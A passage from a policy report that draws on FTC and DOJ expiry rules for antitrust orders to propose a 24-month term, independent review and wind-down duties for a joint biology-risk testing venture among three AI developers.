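### The FTC's limit on its own orders

The safeguards an authority imposes can also have end dates. In 1994 the FTC announced that the main provisions of new competition orders would normally expire after 20 years, and that supplementary provisions would last no more than ten. The following year it applied the 20-year limit to most existing orders. If the government sues over a violation, the period can start again.

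The DOJ's experience shows why a time limit was useful. It had put end dates in most of its settlements since 1979 but left many older ones in force indefinitely, so nobody had needed to ask whether their rules still served a purpose. In 2018 it began to review nearly 1,300 of these older settlements, some of which covered products that hardly anyone still made.

A joint venture's safeguards should outlast the work they govern. The GM-Toyota order was set to end five years after the venture did, which covered the period when information from the plant would still have been valuable.

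### Legal terms and AI model generations

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by September 2026 Epoch AI was scoring its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The gap between these numbered generations was about 13 months, though this is a rough measure because developers also release important updates in between.

| Arrangement | Term or review interval | Model generations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| US public health emergency | 90 days | 0.2 |
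| Biology-test venture | 24 months | 1.8 |
| Defense Production Act agreement | 5 years | 4.6 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, original term | 9 years and 9 months | 9 |
| FTC competition order | 20 years | 18 |

The longer terms would cover so many generations of models that the people who wrote the limits could not have known what they were limiting. Better training methods would also make a fixed cap on computing less restrictive over that time. Very short terms leave too little time to revise the limits. If Congress needs more than a year to update a few definitions, a 90-day deadline will produce extensions instead of revisions. A private venture can work on a shorter cycle than Congress, but it still needs time to hire biologists, write the tests and see how new models perform.

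### An end date for the biology-test venture

Twenty-four months is a reasonable term for the three-developer venture. If the venture spends its first six months hiring and writing questions, it has 18 months left for testing, enough for each parent to produce at least one new generation of models at the recent pace. A twelve-month term would leave only six months for testing and might miss a new generation. A five-year term would give the parents far more time to become dependent on the joint tests and used to dealing with each other.

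The term should end 24 months after work starts or on a fixed calendar date, whichever comes first. This stops the parents from gaining time by starting late, and the FTC used the same combination in 1984. Any later venture between the parents on the same subject should count as part of the original one.

An independent reviewer should examine the venture after twelve months to check whether the joint tests still find dangers that the parents' own tests miss, whether each parent still employs its own testers, and whether the venture has kept to its scope clause. The parents should set aside money for the review at the start, since the experience of the American states suggests that reviews suffer when nobody has time for them. The six-monthly resets of the computing limits would be separate, because they are more technical and should not wait a year.

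If the review is late, the venture should finish tests already under way but start no new ones until the review arrives. This gives the parents a reason to cooperate with the reviewer without stopping a test that might soon reveal a serious danger.

The venture should end at 24 months by default. The parents could apply by month 18 for one extension of up to twelve months, and the reviewer would decide by month 21. The parents would have to explain what new work requires the extra time; the usefulness of the old tests would not be enough. They should also tell the DOJ and FTC about any change. Three months' notice of a refusal would let the staff finish properly and avoid negotiations on the last day.

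If a joint venture ends by default, a valuable safety project might close for lack of a decision. That risk is smaller than it was for the cybersecurity law, because each parent could keep using the finished tests on its own models, and the independent tester could keep the questions up to date without the joint team. The parents would stop sharing staff, chips and meetings, and that sharing creates most of the danger of spillover.

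Some duties would have to survive the venture:

- The parents would have 60 days to complete records and hand over the tests, but could not write new questions.
- The rules on confidentiality and the twelve-month wait before staff join a product team would continue to apply.
- The parents would keep the venture's records for six years, as GM and Toyota had to.
- The tester would still warn a developer about a dangerous flaw discovered before the end.

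The contract could require each parent to deposit, say, $5 million at the start, to keep them from losing interest in the final months. They would get it back in stages, with the last part returned only after they had supplied the promised staff and completed the documentation. Neither the refund nor the reviewer's fee should depend on renewal, because that would give the parents or the reviewer a financial reason to extend the venture.
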